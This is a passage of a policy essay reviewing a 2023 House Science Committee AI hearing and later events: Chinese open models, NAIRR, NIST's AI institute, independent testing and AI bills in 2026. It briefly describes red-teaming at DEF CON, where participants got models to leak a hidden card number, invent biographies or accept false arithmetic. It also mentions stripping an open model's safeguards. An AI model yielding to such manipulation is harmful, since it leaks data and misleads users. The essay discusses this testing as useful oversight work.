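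The Trump administration went further in Delangue's direction. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for leading American open models and said they could become global standards in business and research. It let developers decide whether to release a model. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried that China would benefit from knowledge the United States shared. Delangue welcomed the plan in a VentureBeat article, *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*.

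CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* noted that the plan also directed NIST to check whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line. By then Chinese companies had become the main competition in open models, which few people at the hearing would have predicted.

### China's open models

Dewey Murdick, who led CSET, told the committee in 2023 that deploying language models did not seem to be a priority for China's leaders. He said they feared losing control of what the models might write about the Tiananmen Square massacre or President Xi Jinping. In his written statement, he contrasted this with their strong interest in mass surveillance and military command systems.

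Murdick was right about the fear but wrong about its consequences. Ten weeks after the hearing, the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot to the public with government approval. Chinese developers found they could both deploy models and censor them. Researchers and journalists saw the chatbot of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, delete its own answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026). Murdick's broader forecast, that China would be "never far ahead and never far behind," has proved much more accurate.

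DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step, in January 2025. Tim Fist told a subcommittee of the House Science Committee that spring that DeepSeek's most impressive advances matched American models from about eight months earlier and relied heavily on American technology. Some of that technology was open, including Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers to make some smaller versions of R1. Lieu had worried about this kind of copying. Americans could also copy R1, and within days of its release Hugging Face started a project to reproduce it. At a House hearing on DeepSeek, a member concluded that burdensome rules would hold American developers back while China raced ahead, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

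Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observed that by July 2025, researchers and companies in many countries were building on DeepSeek's models and on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many American companies did the same. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance.

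Airbnb uses customized Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Delangue had said businesses would want cheap, adaptable models like these, though he had hoped they would be American.

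The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American phone networks. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports, so it would depend on China mainly for newer versions. But models are harder to trace than phone equipment, because developers can alter and rename them before putting them into other products. The chairmen consulted leading American developers, who would gain if their customers stopped using free Chinese alternatives.

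The recent evidence on Lieu's question about copying is mixed. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar said that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 the director of the White House science office said that the Chinese company Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Keeping a model closed therefore does not fully protect it from copying, but it does make copying slower and easier to detect, and American companies with closed models still have the strongest systems overall.

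Matheny's warning about misuse looks stronger than it did in 2023. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs on its own. It was about as capable at this as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen wrote that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited public reports that a hacker had broken into several South Korean financial institutions that autumn with a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

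But a testing requirement for American developers would not have stopped Zhipu or DeepSeek. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and start an American program to build open models. The ban might protect some American networks from flaws in the Chinese models, but hackers would ignore it. If the American program produced a model good enough to replace the Chinese ones, hackers could download that too.

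## Paying for research, standards and independent testing

A federal program to build open models would need computing power, data and skilled people. In 2023, witnesses asked Congress to pay for all three, along with better standards and outside testing. Agencies that the Science Committee already oversaw would do most of the work, so the committee could act on these requests more easily than on licensing.

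### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, so that researchers could apply for computing time and data instead of buying their own. Shahin Farshchi, the venture capitalist, urged Congress to authorize and fund the plan.

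Farshchi's main argument was about market power. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere spent more than $100 million to train their largest models, and that only Microsoft, Google and Amazon could supply the computing power. He compared this to Standard Oil's hold on the oil industry. At the hearing he added that Google and Microsoft invested in startups on condition that the startups spend the money on the investor's computers, so a startup that raised billions to compete with Google could hand much of it back to Google.

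Zoe Lofgren asked whether public computing was still viable, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested to members that it might be impossible to catch up. Farshchi thought the country could catch up quickly. He said the three companies had built their data centers for other work, and a facility designed only to train language models could perform better. He did not estimate the cost. The task force's $2.6 billion is about $433 million a year, enough for four training runs at $100 million each if nobody else used the machines. NAIRR could let universities study large models and train smaller ones, but it was far too small to let them compete with OpenAI.

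Researchers lacked more than computing power. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face cited work by CSET, Dewey Murdick's research center, on researchers' need for good data and access to AI systems. Farshchi suggested that the government release its own data, because companies did not know which datasets they could legally use.

He also wanted larger grants for a few top investigators. He said the Defense Department funds research this way, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) spreads its money over more people. He gave the examples of two researchers funded by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. John Schulman, who invented two widely used training methods, went on to co-found OpenAI and design ChatGPT. Jonathan Ho wrote a key paper on diffusion models, which generate images. Farshchi acknowledged the tension between concentrating grants and widening access, and advised Congress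 to do both.

Two successes picked in hindsight are weak evidence, since he did not count the large grants that failed. Schulman and Ho were also doctoral students at Berkeley when they did much of their early work, which supports funding strong laboratories more than seeking out established researchers.

NSF started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024. US-based researchers could apply for time on supercomputers such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the American Institute of Physics. Georgia Tech's Chaouki Abdallah told the committee that NSF was running the pilot with 10 federal agencies and support from 25 partners outside government. Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits, and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. The donations let the pilot start without much new federal money, but they made researchers more dependent on one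 of the companies that worried Farshchi.

By spring 2025 the pilot had made more than 150 awards, according to NYU's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. Julia Stoyanovich, an NYU professor, testified at a hearing on DeepSeek that the United States "simply cannot compete against China" without NAIRR. MeriTalk reported that other witnesses at the hearing also wanted the program made permanent. DeepSeek is an odd argument for a public program, since a Chinese hedge fund paid for the company's computing. The stronger argument for NAIRR is that people other than the developers should be able to study these models.

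The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. The Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired part of the 2023 hearing, reintroduced it in 2025, and the committee approved it again in June 2026 by 29 votes to 0. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Even then, it would only authorize the program, and Congress would have to fund it in a separate spending bill.

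Annual federal non-defense spending on AI research had already nearly quadrupled, from $560 million in 2018 to $2.1 billion in 2023, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows state and federal science policy. A full-scale NAIRR would have added about a fifth to the 2023 figure.

### Matheny's research list

Jason Matheny of RAND gave a more specific list of research for the government to fund. The first item was general methods for testing whether an AI system is safe and secure before anyone deploys it. A test written for one model may be useless for the next, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer.

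Matheny also wanted research on how to design agents, AI systems that act on their own, so that they "persistently follow a set of values in all situations." Developers train a model on a limited number of examples, and it may behave differently in situations unlike those examples. This is probably the hardest item on the list, because nobody can test every situation.

He also proposed controls built into AI chips to stop people from developing large models without safeguards. A chip might stop working in a large cluster unless the operator had a valid digital permit. Such a control could restrict even developers who ignored American law, but engineers would have to make it hard to tamper with, and a chip cannot easily distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, has the narrower aim of verifying where exported chips are.

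Matheny suggested paying for some of this research with prizes. The government pays a prize only for results. Small businesses can compete without writing long grant applications, but they must find the money to do the work first.

DARPA announced a large competition of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the winning team received $4 million. The judges could score the contest because they knew where the planted flaws were. A prize for an agent that keeps to its values would be much harder to judge, at least until researchers make progress on Matheny's first item.

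### NIST's framework and the word "trustworthy"

Matheny and Delangue wanted more money for NIST, the federal standards agency, and nobody on the panel disagreed. Matheny said NIST needed the money to keep applying its AI Risk Management Framework and to participate fully in the international committee that writes AI standards.

The framework's four functions are governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous system.

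Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, liked that the framework was general enough for any company to use. He asked Matheny about "forcing companies to think about AI" by requiring every federal contractor to go through it. Matheny supported using contracts but soon turned to safety tests, which would demand more. In January 2024, Lieu and several colleagues introduced a bill to make federal agencies and their AI suppliers follow the framework, but it did not become law in that Congress.

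Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked Rumman Chowdhury whether a framework for ethical guidelines would be voluntary, and Chowdhury said yes. When Darrell Issa took up the point, he said, "We don't do voluntary here in Congress," interrupting Chowdhury as she began to make an exception for high-risk uses.

Obernolte's complaint about the word "trustworthy" is also relevant to NIST's work. He also objected to saying that AI has values, because he considered "values" a human term. The same objection applies to Matheny's request for agents that follow a set of values, though the request makes sense if "values" means rules of behavior that a tester can check.

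NIST's framework had already listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness. Engineers can measure how often a system fails, but fairness has several mathematical definitions that can conflict, so choosing one is partly a political decision. In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The House Science Committee described Obernolte's own 2026 bill as promoting "trustworthy AI technologies."

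### NIST's AI institute

Two subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI risk management in October 2023. Its purpose, according to the House Science Committee's charter, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), was to examine the methods and tools then available. Two weeks later the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST to develop tests and guidelines.

In December, Lucas, Lofgren and subcommittee leaders of both parties wrote to NIST's director with concerns about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They asked how NIST would choose the recipients, since it had not announced an open competition. They also said that researchers in the field often cited one another without enough outside review and disagreed on basic definitions. Press reports identified RAND as an expected partner, though the letter did not name it.

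Both complaints were reasonable. A young field needs money to develop better methods, as Matheny had argued, but open competition is an obvious way to keep a small group of like-minded organizations from funding and reviewing one another.

In March 2024 Congress cut NIST's budget by about a tenth but allowed up to $10 million for the agency's AI Safety Institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release, and in the autumn it tested one from each company with its British counterpart.

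In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward national security and foreign models. The center later examined DeepSeek's models and, in 2026, signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

No law had established the center, so a commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or close it. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a legal basis and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Members amended it to include work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the center's authorized funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts, but withdrew both.

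### Chowdhury's case for outside testers

A government laboratory can examine only a few models. Chowdhury wanted universities, nonprofits and independent specialists to test them too, and she rejected the idea that this would slow innovation. "Brakes help you drive faster," she told members, because a driver who can stop feels safe at speed. The comparison works well for a hospital or bank deciding whether to buy an AI system, but less well for a developer racing to release one, which may see an outside test mainly as a delay.

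Chowdhury's main example came from Twitter, where in 2021 her team released the program that cropped photos on the site and offered prizes to anyone who found harmful behavior in it. The program scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then cropped around the highest score. Outsiders found that a single dot could change the crop, and that the program tended to crop out people in camouflage. Chowdhury said her team of PhDs would not have thought of these tests.

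The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them to see what raised their scores. Faces scored higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. He could run many tests because he had the program. Twitter laid off most of Chowdhury's team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, so outside researchers could no longer count on this kind of help.

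Chowdhury (2023) therefore wanted the United States to match foreign rules and agreements on access to company data and AI models. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the British government access to their models. The American government later got similar access through NIST's institute, but independent researchers did not.

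She expected companies to object on grounds of privacy, security and intellectual property, and answered that newer techniques let researchers analyze sensitive data without exposing it. These techniques can help protect personal records, but they are less useful when a company fears that testers will help its competitors or learn how to misuse a model.

Access would also be of little use without people trained to test the models. New York City was about to begin enforcing a 2021 law requiring independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Chowdhury said technology companies often hired the few people who could do such work. Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University later checked 391 employers in the city and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were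 breaking it.

### The DEF CON exercise

Chowdhury hoped to train more testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In August 2023, she and her co-organizers gave visitors 50 minutes each at a laptop with language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The organizers hid the models' names and offered 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make up a false biography. Participants submitted successful conversations to judges for points. The White House supported the event, and the Knight Foundation helped pay for hundreds of community college students to attend.

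About 2,240 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations. Judges accepted roughly 15% of these as successful. One student persuaded a model that 9 + 10 = 21 by presenting it as an inside joke.

The participants were trying to cause failures, and some challenges were much easier than others, so the 15% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. They also could not discover much about serious cyberattacks or biological weapons in 50 minutes of typing. The event worked better as training and as a demonstration that ordinary people can find flaws. Because the developers had agreed to take part, nobody there risked a lawsuit for testing without permission.

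### Why testers fear lawsuits

People who test AI models without permission worry about two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and it allows both lawsuits by companies and criminal charges. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A tester who gets around a model's safeguards might face a claim under either law, though courts have not settled how they apply to AI.

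Chowdhury acknowledged that the Justice Department had improved matters in 2022 by telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop private companies from suing, which she considered one of the greatest risks, and it does not affect state anti-hacking laws, which are often vaguer.

Lofgren had tried to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after the programmer Aaron Swartz died in 2013 while facing charges under it. She told Chowdhury that "large vested interests" had blocked her bill, and wondered whether noncommercial testers could get protection by registering with the government. Chowdhury thought that would be a great start, if someone checked that the testers were noncommercial.

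Progress since then has been slow. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Some companies have made such promises but can change them. That October, the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias and other harmful behavior in AI systems from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought the main obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms, such as the power to close a tester's account, rather than from the ban.

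*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 to require audits and public reports from developers of the most advanced models. Official auditors would face little legal risk under anti-hacking law, but the bill would not give any more protection to a student who found a flaw at home.

### A new office or a new agency

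Chowdhury also proposed an Office of Responsible Use of Technology. It would lend experts to existing agencies, study how AI affects Americans, and help agencies coordinate their rules, but would not regulate anyone itself. She modeled it on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose board she sat on.

Murdick thought Congress might need a stronger, semi-independent body if it decided to license AI software. The body would check how agencies used and oversaw AI, direct people with problems to the right place, and cover areas that no agency regulated. He was less sure of this idea than Chowdhury was of her office. He asked who would pay for the body, how long it would take to set up, how to stop large companies from capturing it, and whether an existing agency could do the job.

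The office Chowdhury proposed was the safer first step, because a shortage of experts would also hamper a new regulator. But the office would depend on other agencies having enough authority, and Murdick was right that some uses of AI fall outside any agency's authority. Congress has created neither the office nor a new regulator. CAISI is closer to Chowdhury's idea because it is not a regulator, but it mostly tests models and does not study how AI affects the public.

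The two also differed on international oversight. Chowdhury wanted a global body of governments, companies and civil society, with some enforcement power, for problems too big for one country, such as child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic institutions. Murdick preferred to begin with a sound domestic system and work with allies. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can enforce anything.

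### Incidents, skills and whether policies work

Murdick wanted both voluntary and mandatory reporting of harm from AI, so officials could see where systems were failing. He also wanted to reconsider who pays for the damage. He wrote that software companies often release products without thorough testing and then disclaim responsibility in the license users accept.

His largest request was for training to teach people when to rely on an AI system and when to ignore it, much as soldiers and firefighters learn what to expect from their teammates. He recommended AI lessons in schools, short courses at community colleges, and federal hiring rules that give credit for AI certificates. Farshchi, who had attended a community college in California, wanted these colleges to prepare workers for jobs that AI would soon create.

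Murdick also called for making it easier for skilled workers to immigrate. Deborah Ross cited a CSET finding that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad. Murdick praised Canada for letting a skilled immigrant's whole family start work on the day of approval. In September 2025, however, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists.

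The last request was for a way to tell whether policies work. Murdick's example was the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which might slow Chinese AI but might also reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage China to build its own chips. Officials would need to track these effects and adjust the rules, and he supported a proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis as one possible way to do it. Tracking the effects would be cheap compared with NAIRR, though it is hard to know what China would have built without the limits.

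### The committee's bills

The CREATE AI Act was one of nine AI bills that the committee approved in September 2024, as Tech Policy Press recorded. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Several returned in June 2026, when the committee approved ten bills on AI and data centers. Six of them correspond closely to requests from the 2023 hearing:

| Request in 2023 | Bill approved in June 2026 | Committee vote |
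|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power and data (Farshchi) | CREATE AI Act | 29–0 |
| Government data for training (Farshchi) | AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | 29–0 |
| Support for NIST's AI work (Matheny) | AI Security and Innovation Act | 29–0 |
| Reports of AI incidents (Murdick) | AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | 29–0 |
| AI lessons in schools (Murdick) | LIFT AI Act | 34–1 |
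| Training for AI testers (Chowdhury) | Workforce for AI Trust Act | 35–0 |

The votes were nearly unanimous partly because the bills require little of companies. Reporting a flaw would be voluntary, though Murdick had wanted some reports to be mandatory. The flaw-reporting bill would give outside testers a national database for their findings, but the committee mentions no protection from lawsuits in its summary. Members voted down an amendment for up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools.

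Some of these programs may depend on Congress reaching a harder agreement about state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would make existing federal AI programs permanent but let the federal government override state AI laws for three years. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.
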